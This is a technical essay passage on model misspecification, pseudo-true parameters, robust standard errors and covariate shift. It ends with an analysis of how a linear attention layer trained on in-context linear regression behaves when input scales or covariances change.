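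$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f(X\mid\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - D(g\,\|\,f_\theta), \qquad D(g\,\|\,f_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f(X\mid\theta)}\right].$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the true one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term does not involve $\theta$, so with unlimited data, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing $D$. If the family contains $g$, the minimum is zero and the true parameter attains it. If not, the estimate converges to the $\theta^*$ with the smallest divergence, called the pseudo-true parameter, provided that this minimizer is unique and the family meets some technical conditions. Peter Huber studied this limit in 1967, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed how to draw inferences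 about it and test for misspecification.

Suppose buses leave exactly every ten minutes and passengers arrive at random, so waiting times are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes. An analyst who doesn't know the timetable fits an exponential distribution, with density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$. The average log-likelihood converges to $\log\lambda-5\lambda$, which is highest at $\lambda^*=0.2$.

| Quantity | Fitted exponential | Truth |
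|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Median wait | 3.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share waiting over 10 minutes | 13.5% | 0% |

The mean is exactly right and the other two are badly wrong, although all three come from the same $\lambda^*$. White writes that, in general, the estimator has a well-defined limit but "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, calls the pseudo-true parameter the actual target of the fitting procedure, which leaves the analyst to decide whether that target is acceptable.

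The limit also depends on the fitting method. If waits were exponential, the analyst could choose $\lambda$ to match the sample median instead and get the same answer with somewhat less precision. With uniform waits, matching the median gives $\lambda=0.139$ instead of 0.2, however much data the analyst collects. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) makes this point about economic models that imply more restrictions than they have parameters, so that several estimators are available. It found 22 such papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024, 14 of which reported no results from the estimator that would be most precise if the model were correct. Andrews and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for people who expect their models to be wrong, but it gives researchers room to pick a convenient answer.

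### Robust standard errors around a wrong target

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a maximum likelihood estimate assumes that the model is correct. The widely used replacement comes from expanding the first-order condition for $\hat\theta$ around $\theta^*$. With $z=\partial\log f(X\mid\theta)/\partial\theta$ and $z'$ its derivative in $\theta$, both at $\theta^*$, and with $n$ observations,

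$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\to\; N\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_g(z)}{\mathbb{E}_g[z']^2}\right).$$

If the model is correct, $\mathrm{Var}_g(z)=-\mathbb{E}_g[z']$ and the variance reduces to the textbook formula. This equality generally fails when the model is wrong, so the analyst estimates the numerator and denominator separately from the sample. With several parameters, the numerator becomes a matrix between two copies of an inverse matrix, hence the name "sandwich estimator". Standard errors computed from this estimator are called "robust".

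Sandwich standard errors are robust standard errors for $\theta^*$, since the expansion is around $\theta^*$. If an analyst observes 10,000 waits with a mean of 5 minutes and wants the median wait, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 3.40 to 3.53 minutes, and the sandwich gives 3.43 to 3.51. The sandwich interval describes the sampling error correctly, but both intervals miss the true median, which is 5 minutes.

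Robust standard errors can therefore do little to rescue an analysis. David Freedman's *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) observes that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so robust ones are unlikely to help much. If the two differ a lot, something in the model is wrong. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that it "requires considerable optimism" to assume that nothing else is biased, and would rather treat the difference as evidence of a problem with the model. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) makes the same complaint about inference on pseudo-true values in general, which has statistical guarantees but leaves open how those values relate to what economists wanted to know.

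If the pseudo-true parameter equals the target, only the estimated uncertainty is wrong, and the sandwich variance estimator is enough to correct it. The mean wait was such a case, and the equality there was not a coincidence.

### Recovering a mean with the wrong distribution

Suppose the analyst has a correct formula $m(x;\theta)$ for the average output at each input, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=m(x;\theta_0)$ for some $\theta_0$, but is wrong about everything else: the shape of the noise, its variance, and how the variance changes with $x$. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for maximum likelihood to recover $\theta_0$ anyway. The assumed distribution has to belong to a linear exponential family, meaning that its log density has the form

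$$\log f(y\mid m)=A(m)+B(y)+C(m)\,y,$$

where $m$ is its mean. The normal distribution with fixed variance, the Poisson, the exponential and the yes-or-no Bernoulli distribution all qualify.

The form is sufficient because $y$ enters the part that depends on $m$ only linearly. The derivative of the log density in $m$ is $A'(m)+C'(m)y$. Under $f$ itself this derivative has expectation zero, which forces $A'(m)=-C'(m)\,m$, so the derivative equals

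$$C'(m)\,(y-m).$$

Now let $y$ come from any distribution with mean $m_0$. The expected derivative is $C'(m)(m_0-m)$. It depends on the true distribution only through its mean, because the derivative is linear in $y$. Since $C'$ is positive, the expected log-likelihood rises until $m=m_0$ and falls afterwards. This holds at each input, so $\theta_0$ gives the best fit at all of them.

Here is a sketch of the converse. For the method to work whatever the true distribution is, the derivative at $m$ must average to zero under every distribution with mean $m$, including distributions on just two points, one on each side of $m$. For a two-point distribution, the average is zero only if the derivative's values at the two points are proportional to their signed distances from $m$. So the derivative must be a multiple of $y-m$, and integrating it over $m$ gives the linear exponential form.

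An analyst can therefore fit a Poisson model to rainfall, which does not come in whole numbers, and still recover average rainfall if the formula for the average is right. The standard errors will be wrong, but the sandwich estimator corrects them. The Laplace distribution, whose negative log-likelihood is the absolute error, does not have this property. The derivative of its log density depends only on whether $y$ is above or below $m$, so it averages to zero when $m$ is the median. That is why the model of bus delays in the opening example missed the effect of the roadworks on the mean.

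### Recovering a direction with the wrong curve

The result on means requires a correct mean formula but no assumptions about the inputs. David Brillinger's *A Generalized Linear Model with "Gaussian" Regressor Variables* (1982) gives a recovery result that allows the mean formula to be wrong but requires normally distributed inputs.

Suppose the output depends on the inputs through one weighted sum, $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=h(\beta^\top x)$, where the link function $h$ is unknown, and the analyst fits a linear model by least squares anyway. If the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the fitted slopes converge to $k\beta$ for some number $k$. These slopes have the right ratios if $k \neq 0$ and the right direction if $k > 0$, but their overall size may be wrong.

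To see why, write $t=\beta^\top x$. The least-squares slopes converge to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[x\,h(t)]$. Among all normal inputs that share the same value of $t$, the average input is $\Sigma\beta\,t/(\beta^\top\Sigma\beta)$, a fixed vector times $t$. Substituting this average for $x$ gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x\,h(t)] = k\,\beta, \qquad k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,h(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}.$$

If $y$ is 1 when $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $t$ has variance 1, then $k$ is about 0.4. The fitted slope vector has the right direction, but its entries are too small by a constant factor. If $h(t)=t^2$, then $k=0$, because the contributions from positive and negative values of $t$ cancel, and the fit contains no information about $\beta$.

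A similar argument covers any loss that is convex in the score, as long as the whole distribution of $y$, not just its mean, depends on $x$ only through $t$. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a linear score by its average over all inputs with the same $t$ cannot raise the expected loss. With normal inputs, that average is a constant plus a multiple of $t$, so no direction gives a lower expected loss than the direction of $\beta$. This explains why, as mentioned in Case 1, logistic regression with two classes and normal inputs recovers the right direction under a wrong link.

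Least squares can recover the wrong direction when the assumption about inputs fails. For example, let $y=(x_1+x_2)^3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. When both are normal, the least-squares slopes are 6 and 6, which is the correct ratio. If $x_1$ is instead a coin flip between $-1$ and $1$, which has the same mean and variance, the slopes become 4 and 6. The recovered direction is then 11 degrees off, even though the relation between inputs and output has not changed.

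A covariate shift can therefore break Brillinger's result, while the result on means survives any covariate shift.

### Quantities that do not depend on where the inputs fall

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations*, turned this difference into a definition. They treat anything a regression produces, such as a slope, as a function $\theta$ of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. That distribution has two parts: the distribution $P_X$ of the inputs, and the conditional distribution $P_{Y\mid X}$ of the output given the input. The quantity $\theta$ is well-specified for $P_{Y\mid X}$ if

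$$\theta(P_{Y\mid X}\otimes P_X)=\theta(P_{Y\mid X}\otimes P'_X)$$

for all acceptable input distributions $P_X$ and $P'_X$, where "acceptable" excludes distributions that leave the fit undetermined, such as one that puts every input at the same point.

Buja and colleagues define misspecification for one quantity at a time, which is less demanding than the usual definition for a whole model. Least-squares slopes are well-specified exactly when the conditional mean is linear, even if the noise is skewed and its variance depends on the input. The average noise variance is well-specified exactly when the variance is the same at every input. Buja and colleagues prove that a quantity that solves an estimating equation, such as a first-order condition, is well-specified exactly when a single parameter value satisfies the equation on average at each input separately. Likelihoods from a linear exponential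 family meet this condition when the formula for the mean is correct.

A covariate shift changes $P_X$ and leaves $P_{Y\mid X}$ alone, so a well-specified quantity is by definition one that no covariate shift can move. If training minimizes the loss that matters and the minimizer is well-specified, the same parameter is also the best in its class on the new inputs, and its excess risk there is zero. If the minimizer is not well-specified, some shifts will move it. For a linear fit with squared error, the cost of keeping the old slopes is

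$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\big((\beta_{\text{train}}-\beta_{\text{new}})^\top x\big)^2\right],$$

where $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is the best coefficient vector for the new inputs. Low error on the training inputs does not make this term small. The training error measures how well the line fits where the data were, and the term depends on how far the best line moves when the data go elsewhere.

Ridge regression can violate the definition even when the true function is a straight line. With one input of mean zero and variance $v$, a true slope $b$ and a penalty $\lambda$ added to the mean squared error, the fitted slope is $b\,v/(v+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$, this is half the true slope when $v=1$ and nine tenths of it when $v=9$. A fixed penalty added to the total squared error instead becomes negligible as data accumulate, but if a model learned such a penalty in training and applied it to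 short prompts, its fitted slope would still depend on the input variance.

A stable quantity can still be the wrong one. In the bus-delay example, the median may be perfectly stable across inputs when the goal is the mean. Andrews and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which people receive different amounts of a treatment and the model assumes the amounts were assigned at random. This assumption can fail in ways that can't be detected from the data, so the model fits the observed distribution perfectly but still gives the wrong average effect.

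Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show how a quantity that depends on the inputs can mislead people who study a single population. If income rises with education along the same curve for men and women in some industry, but the two groups have different amounts of education, straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. An analyst may conclude that education pays off differently for men and women, when the groups differ only in how much education they have. Trials of the same education subsidy in two regions could seem to give conflicting results for the same reason.

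The definition also suggests testing a coefficient by reweighting the data. Giving some inputs more weight than others imitates a covariate shift, so a well-specified coefficient should not change, apart from sampling noise. Buja and colleagues tried this on counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative when they gave more weight to tracts with a low percentage and positive when they gave more weight to tracts with a high one. A single regression on all the tracts averages over this reversal. Reweighting can only imitate shifts within the range of the data, though, so a coefficient that passes the test may still change when inputs go outside that range.

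### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Let $y=x^2$ with no noise, let the inputs be uniform on an interval of length $L$ with midpoint $c$, and fit a line by least squares. Since $x^2=c^2+2c(x-c)+(x-c)^2$, only the last term is nonlinear. It is symmetric around $c$, so the best line replaces it with its average, $L^2/12$. The slope is therefore $2c$, and the mean squared error is $L^4/180$.

On $[0,1]$ the best line is $x-\tfrac16$, with slope 1 and mean squared error $1/180$. This line accounts for 94% of the variance of $y$, and moderate noise in the data would make the curvature hard to notice. On $[1,2]$ the best line is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, with slope 3 and the same mean squared error.

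If we keep the line fitted on $[0,1]$ but move the inputs to $[1,2]$, it differs from the best line for the new inputs by $2(x-1)$. The mean square of this difference is $4/3$, or $240/180$. Adding the best line's own error of $1/180$ gives the old line a mean squared error of $241/180$. At $x=2$, for example, it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4. The error is 241 times larger than on $[0,1]$, even though the relation $y=x^2$ is unchanged and the best line for each interval fits equally well. More training data from $[0,1]$ would not help, since $x-\tfrac16$ is already the pseudo-true line for those inputs.

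A model that fits a new line to every prompt would find the slope of 3 and predict well, provided the examples in the prompt come from $[1,2]$. In the $\text{sign}(wx)$ example of Case 1, refitting caused the harm because the learner minimized the hinge loss but was judged by its error rate. Here the learner minimizes squared error and is also judged by it, so refitting on enough examples from the new inputs cannot do worse than keeping the old line. But if the examples in the prompt lie in $[0,1]$ and the question is about $x=2$, the refitted line gives the same bad answer as the old one.

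### Weighting the training data

Someone who knows where the new inputs will fall can correct for the shift during training. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the two input densities and define the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. For any loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)],$$

because the weights cancel the training density and put the new one in its place. Minimizing the weighted loss on the training data therefore leads to the pseudo-true parameter for the new inputs. This is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced for covariate shift in 2000.

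The identity requires the training data to cover every region where new inputs can fall. If the inputs move from $[0,1]$ to $[1,2]$, the weights do not exist, and no reweighting of examples below 1 can show how $y$ behaves above 1. If the inputs instead move from $[0,1]$ to $[\tfrac12,1]$, the weights are 2 on the upper half and 0 on the lower half. The weighted fit then has a slope of 1.5, which is the best slope for the upper half, and the error there falls from $1/180$ to $1/2880$.

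Even so, weighting has a drawback, because in this example it discards half the data. Shimodaira showed that when the model is well-specified, no weighted estimate is more precise than the unweighted one in large samples. The table extends the parabola example to $n$ training examples from $[0,1]$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It gives the approximate expected excess squared error over the best line for the new inputs, ignoring the small contribution of the curvature to sampling error.

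| True relation | New inputs | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $[\tfrac12,1]$ | $2\sigma^2/n$ | $4\sigma^2/n$ |
| $x^2$ | $[\tfrac12,1]$ | $1/192+2\sigma^2/n$ | $4\sigma^2/n$ |
| Straight line | $[1,2]$ | $14\sigma^2/n$ | impossible |
| $x^2$ | $[1,2]$ | $4/3+14\sigma^2/n$ | impossible |

When the truth is a straight line, weighting doubles the excess error. When the truth is $x^2$, weighting removes a constant $1/192$ from the excess error, but this outweighs the added noise only if the sample is large enough. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, that takes about 100 examples. With fewer, the unweighted fit predicts better, even though it converges to the wrong line.

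The rows for $[1,2]$ show the effect of a severe shift. If the truth is a straight line, the error is seven times what it would be on $[0,1]$, but more data can make it as small as one likes. If the truth is a parabola, an excess error of $4/3$ remains however much data is used.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a general version of the first half of this contrast. They showed that, for a broad class of well-specified parametric models and enough data, the excess risk of plain maximum likelihood on the new inputs is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, at most

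$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_{\text{new}}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

Each $\mathcal{I}$ is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the expected loss curves around the true parameter for the given inputs. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_{\text{train}}$ is large in directions that the training inputs leave uncertain, and $\mathcal{I}_{\text{new}}$ is large in directions that matter for the new predictions. In the straight-line rows of the table, the trace of their product is 2 for $[\tfrac12,1]$ and 14 for $[1,2]$. Ge and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order for every method, so even methods that use the new input distribution can't beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Shimodaira had compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, and only in the limit of unlimited data.

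Ge and colleagues' result does not require the ratio of the two densities to be bounded, so it can cover extrapolation. The guarantee no longer holds once the model is misspecified. They show that there are cases in which plain maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameter for the new inputs and weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right one. They bound the error of the weighted method when the density ratio is bounded, but they prove it optimal only for a specially constructed example. The argument for weighting under misspecification is therefore that it estimates the right parameter. It is mostly unknown whether another method could do so with less data.

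In practice the density ratio must be estimated, which adds another source of error. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them magnifies the errors in both. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) point out in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that even a good estimate of the ratio usually converges more slowly than the regression parameters would on their own, which slows the convergence of the whole procedure.

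Their alternative adds a flexible estimate $\hat f(x)$ of the average output at each input. They first measure how far the simple model's predictions are from $\hat f$ on the new inputs, which doesn't require outputs. They then use the weighted training data only to correct for errors in $\hat f$. If $\hat f$ is accurate, the correction doesn't affect which parameter is best, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are accurate, the correction cancels the errors in $\hat f$. The method converges to the right parameter if either $\hat f$ or the weights converge to their true values. An accurate $\hat f$ could make the predictions by itself, so the method is mainly useful to people who need a simple parametric model for other reasons.

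### Flexible models

Ge and colleagues argue that theory for well-specified models is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation. If the model class contains the true function, the best fit is that function and does not change with the input distribution. Earlier work on flexible models mostly assumed that the class contains the true function, and found that weighting is often unnecessary.

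Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, examined flexible models that are still misspecified, such as a class of smooth functions when the true function has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits functions from a class determined by a chosen measure of similarity between inputs and penalizes complicated functions. Depending on the similarity measure, the class can be as small as the straight lines or large enough to approximate almost anything. They proved that the fit converges to the projection of the true function onto the class, meaning the closest member in mean squared distance. This distance is an average over inputs, so the projection depends on how they are weighted. As in Shimodaira's result for parameter vectors, the fit converges to the projection for the training inputs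 without weights and to the projection for the new inputs with importance weights.

The problem shrinks as the model class grows, because a rich class has members close to the truth everywhere in the training range, so the projections for different input distributions lie close together. Gogolashvili and colleagues use this to explain experiments on neural networks. In one such experiment, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that importance weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes in the training data. Later theoretical work found some benefit from weighting in neural networks, so it is not settled how much weighting helps them. Gogolashvili and colleagues also found that capping very large weights can speed up convergence, but too low a cap makes the target slightly wrong.

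A more flexible model helps much less outside the range of the training data. We can fit the same parabola with ten separate lines, one on each tenth of $[0,1]$. The mean squared error on $[0,1]$ then drops from $1/180$ to about one in 1.8 million, and any shift of the inputs within $[0,1]$ does almost no harm. But the last line, extended to $[1,2]$, has an error of about 0.25 there, roughly 46 times the error of the best single line for those inputs. Using more pieces lowers this error only to 0.2, because the last line approaches the tangent to the parabola at $x=1$. A quadratic fitted to the same data would have no error on either interval. Both models are almost perfect on $[0,1]$, so the training data provide almost no basis for choosing between them.

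## Case 3: an attention layer that learns linear regression from its prompt

Gradient descent produces the surrogate in this case, whereas a person chose it in the first two. The model is a single layer of linear attention. Each training prompt contains examples of a new linear relation, followed by an input whose output the layer must predict. The outer loss is the squared error of that prediction. The layer is simple enough that an exact formula describes what it computes after training. This formula matches least squares on inputs like those in training and gives the size of the error on other inputs.

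### Gradient steps inside attention

The opening section gave the simplest version of the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which one layer computes the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step from zero. The full construction takes several steps, one per layer, by changing the data instead of the model. If a gradient step adds $\Delta W$ to the weights $W$ of the linear model, the new error on example $j$ is

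$$(W+\Delta W)x_j - y_j \;=\; Wx_j - (y_j-\Delta W x_j).$$

The right-hand side is the error of the old weights on a new target. Subtracting $\Delta W x_j$ from every target therefore changes the errors exactly as updating the weights would.

This suits a transformer, because each layer adds something to the vector at every position. Every position holds a pair $(x_j,y_j)$ except the last, which holds the new input $x$ with a zero in place of the unknown output. The keys and queries contain the $x$ parts and the values contain the $y$ parts, so attention can compute $\Delta W x_j$ and subtract it from the $y$ part at every position, including the last. The next layer then takes the next step using the changed targets.

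Suppose the prompt contains the examples $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ and the new input 3, and the step size is 0.5. The average of $y_ix_i$ is 2, so the first step gives $\Delta W=1$. The targets shrink to 1 and $-1$, and the entry for the new input, which starts at zero, becomes $-3$. The second step gives $\Delta W=0.5$ and moves that entry to $-4.5$. Further steps approach $-6$, the negative of the correct answer.

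*Gradient Descent in Activation Space*, Blaine's detailed critique of this work, considers one measurement from von Oswald and colleagues' experiments on single trained layers the most important. This measurement compares how the predictions of the trained layer and of a gradient step change when the new input changes slightly. If two linear predictors always respond in the same direction, they are the same predictor up to a constant factor. The responses of the trained layer and the gradient step had a cosine similarity of 1. Equal losses would have been weaker evidence, because different algorithms can reach the same loss.

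### What training converges to

A plain gradient step works well only if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If their covariance is $\Lambda$ and the true relation is $y=w^\top x$, one step of size 1 on a long prompt predicts $x^\top\Lambda w$ instead of $x^\top w$, which overweights directions in which the inputs vary a lot. To correct this, the layer needs a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the outer loss has global minima that achieve small errors on such inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved at about the same time that training reaches a global minimum.

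In their setting, each training prompt has $N$ examples. The inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, and every prompt has its own $w$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on an unlimited supply of prompts. For a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\right), \qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I.$$

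The outer loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies two blocks of the layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence by showing that, from suitable small initial weights, the squared length of the gradient stays at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss. Training therefore cannot stall before it reaches the minimum.

The form of $\Gamma$ follows from a short calculation. Let $S$ be the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over a training prompt, and let $A$ be whatever matrix the layer applies in place of $\Gamma^{-1}$. Since $y_i=w^\top x_i$, the average of $y_ix_i$ is $Sw$, and the prediction is $x^\top ASw$. Averaged over $w$ and the new input, the squared error is

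$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Lambda\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]\,A^\top-A\Lambda-\Lambda A^\top+I\big)\Big],$$

which is lowest at $A=\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}$. If $S$ were always equal to $\Lambda$, this would be $\Lambda^{-1}$. But $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, and for normal inputs $\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\Lambda\Gamma$, so the best matrix is $\Gamma^{-1}$.

Ordinary least squares predicts $x^\top S^{-1}b$, where $b$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ and $S$ now comes from the new prompt. The layer computes the same $b$ but multiplies it by $\Gamma^{-1}$ instead of $S^{-1}$. When training prompts are long, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. When the new prompt is also long and its inputs come from the training distribution, $S$ is close to $\Lambda$ too, so the two predictions nearly agree.

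The comparison also identifies an inner objective. Half the mean squared error of a linear predictor $\varphi$ on the prompt is $\tfrac12\varphi^\top S\varphi-\varphi^\top b$ plus a constant. The layer's implicit predictor, $\Gamma^{-1}b$, is the exact minimizer of

$$L_{\text{in}}(\varphi)=\tfrac12\,\varphi^\top\Gamma\varphi-\varphi^\top b,$$

which is the same expression with a matrix fixed in training where the prompt's own $S$ should be. We can say that the layer takes a single preconditioned step on the right objective, or that it fully minimizes a slightly wrong one. Both descriptions give the same prediction for every prompt, so no experiment on the layer's outputs could decide between them.

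Because $\Gamma$ is larger than $\Lambda$, the layer shrinks its predictions toward zero. This is sensible for prompts of the training length, where $S$ is noisy, but the layer also does it on longer prompts. Suppose the input has 20 dimensions, each with variance 1, and the training prompts have 40 examples. Then $\Gamma=1.525\,I$, and even on an infinitely long prompt the layer predicts only 66% of the correct value. Its mean squared error is 12% of the mean square of the correct answers. Training on prompts of 100 examples lowers this to 3%. Least squares would have no error after 20 noiseless examples. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the excess error has one part that falls as $1/M$ and another that falls as $1/N^2$, and a longer test prompt reduces only the first.

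### New tasks and new questions

The formula contains no assumption about the labels, so it also applies to prompts unlike any in training. If the labels are noisy, the noise averages out of $b$ on a long prompt. If $w$ is much larger than the training weights, the prediction grows in proportion. (Models trained on a limited set of recurring tasks can behave differently, as Case 4 describes.)

The test labels can also be nonlinear in the inputs, even though the layer was trained only on linear ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that when training and test prompts are long and their inputs have the same distribution, the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor, $\Lambda^{-1}\mathbb{E}[xy]$. This is the pseudo-true parameter of a least-squares fit from Case 2. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are standard normal numbers and $y=x^3$. The average of $yx$ is then $\mathbb{E}[x^4]=3$,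 so the layer predicts $3x$. Its mean squared error is 6, the lowest possible for a straight line.

The new input can also come from a different distribution than the examples. If the relation is linear, and the examples resemble the training inputs and are numerous enough to cover all directions, $\Gamma^{-1}S$ is close to the identity and the prediction is about right for any $x$. With ten examples in 20 dimensions of equal variance, a new input perpendicular to all ten gets a prediction of zero. Garg and colleagues, whose 2022 transformer experiments prompted much of this theory, observed the same behavior in larger models. A curved relation brings back the extrapolation problem from Case 2. In the cubic example, the layer predicts 9 at $x=3$, where the true value is 27.

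### Inputs on a different scale

Covariate shifts that affect the examples cause much more trouble. Let the prompt's inputs have covariance $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ and let the relation still be exactly linear. With long prompts, the layer predicts

$$\hat y \approx x^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda_{\text{new}}\,w.$$

If every input is $c$ times as large as in training, then $\Lambda_{\text{new}}=c^2\Lambda$, and the prediction is $c^2$ times the correct value. The squared error is $(c^2-1)^2$ times the square of the correct value.

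| Inputs multiplied by | Prediction divided by correct value | Layer's squared error / signal | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 0 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in this table. At $c=2$ the layer's error is nine times that, while least squares is exact. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it only brings $S$ closer to $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ and doesn't change $\Gamma$, which is fixed after training.

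A change of units is enough to cause this. Suppose a layer was trained on lengths in meters, measured from their average, and then receives the same data in feet. The inputs are 3.28 times as large but the target outputs are the same, so the predictions are 3.28², or about 10.8, times too large.

A covariance can change in correlation as well as scale. Suppose the training inputs were two independent numbers with variance 1. In a new prompt they have a correlation of 0.8, and $y=x_1$, so the second input has no effect. The average of $yx$ is then $(1,\,0.8)$, and the layer predicts $x_1+0.8x_2$. The second input gets a weight of 0.8 only because $x_2$ tends to be high when $x_1$ is. The mean squared error is 64% of the variance of $y$. Least squares uses the correlation in the prompt to separate the effects of the two inputs, but the layer doesn't.

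The linear relation holds for every input in these examples, so the least-squares slopes are well-specified in the sense of Case 2. Covariate shift therefore does not change those slopes, but it does change the minimizer of the layer's inner objective.

### Training on many input distributions

Zhang and colleagues also found that varying the input covariance during training does not fix a single linear layer. Gradient descent again reaches a global minimum, but the minimum is a poor compromise because the layer must apply the same matrix to every prompt.

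The one-dimensional case shows how the compromise arises. Let the input variance $v$ differ between prompts, and let the layer multiply $b$ by a number $g$. On long prompts it predicts $gv$ times the correct value. The new input also has variance $v$, so the expected outer loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v\,(gv-1)^2\big]=g^2\,\mathbb{E}[v^3]-2g\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]+\mathbb{E}[v],$$

and the best $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[v^2]/\mathbb{E}[v^3]$. If $v$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then $\mathbb{E}[v^2]=2$ and $\mathbb{E}[v^3]=6$, so $g=\tfrac13$. Averaged over prompts, the prediction is one third of the correct value. The layer is accurate only when $v$ happens to be near 3. Prompts with large variances determine $g$ because errors on them are the most expensive, although most prompts have $v$ below 1. The remaining loss is a third of the average signal, and no further training can lower it.

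### Deeper and nonlinear transformers

A deeper model can do better because it can use the prompt's inputs more than once. Suppose each of $K$ layers takes a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on data with one input of variance $v$. The remaining squared error is $(1-\eta v)^{2K}$ times the signal. With ten steps of size 0.2, it is about 1% of the signal at $v=1$, zero at $v=5$ and about 1% again at $v=9$. At $v=16$, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the squared error grows to about seven million times the signal. This calculation is idealized, but it shows how a model with fixed step sizes could handle a range of input scales well and fail outside it.

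Experiments on full transformers showed a similar range, with much milder failures. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on linear regression in 20 dimensions, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some models only on inputs with variance 1 in every direction, and others on inputs whose variances were drawn anew from an exponential distribution for each prompt. They then tested the models on inputs with random variances of the second kind, scaling the inputs by 1, 2 or 3 and so multiplying the variances by 1, 4 or 9.

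The larger models trained on a single covariance handled random variances at the original scale, which a single linear layer could not, but they failed at scales 4 and 9. Training on varied covariances improved results at the larger scales, though the models still did not match least squares at 9. Varied training did not fix the single linear layer.

The same experiments showed an unrelated weakness, a jump in errors when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect GPT-2's positional encodings, learned vectors that mark each token's place in the prompt, because the vectors for later places are never trained. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) supported this explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, where removing the positional encodings greatly improved their transformers' performance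 on prompts of unfamiliar length.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear transformers with several layers usually beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that they named GD++ fits these models better. In addition to taking gradient steps, GD++ repeatedly replaces each input $x_j$ by $(I-\gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the prompt's inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so later steps make more even progress. The correction depends on the prompt's own covariance, which is information that a single layer lacks.

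Blaine is wary of this finding because a new algorithm with an adjustable parameter gives researchers more freedom to find a match. Blaine also finds it odd that a better method appears only in the deeper models. A commenter on the critique replied that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression, which would make it less ad hoc. GD++ appears only in deeper models because it changes the inputs in one layer to improve a step in a later one, so a single-layer model has no use for it.

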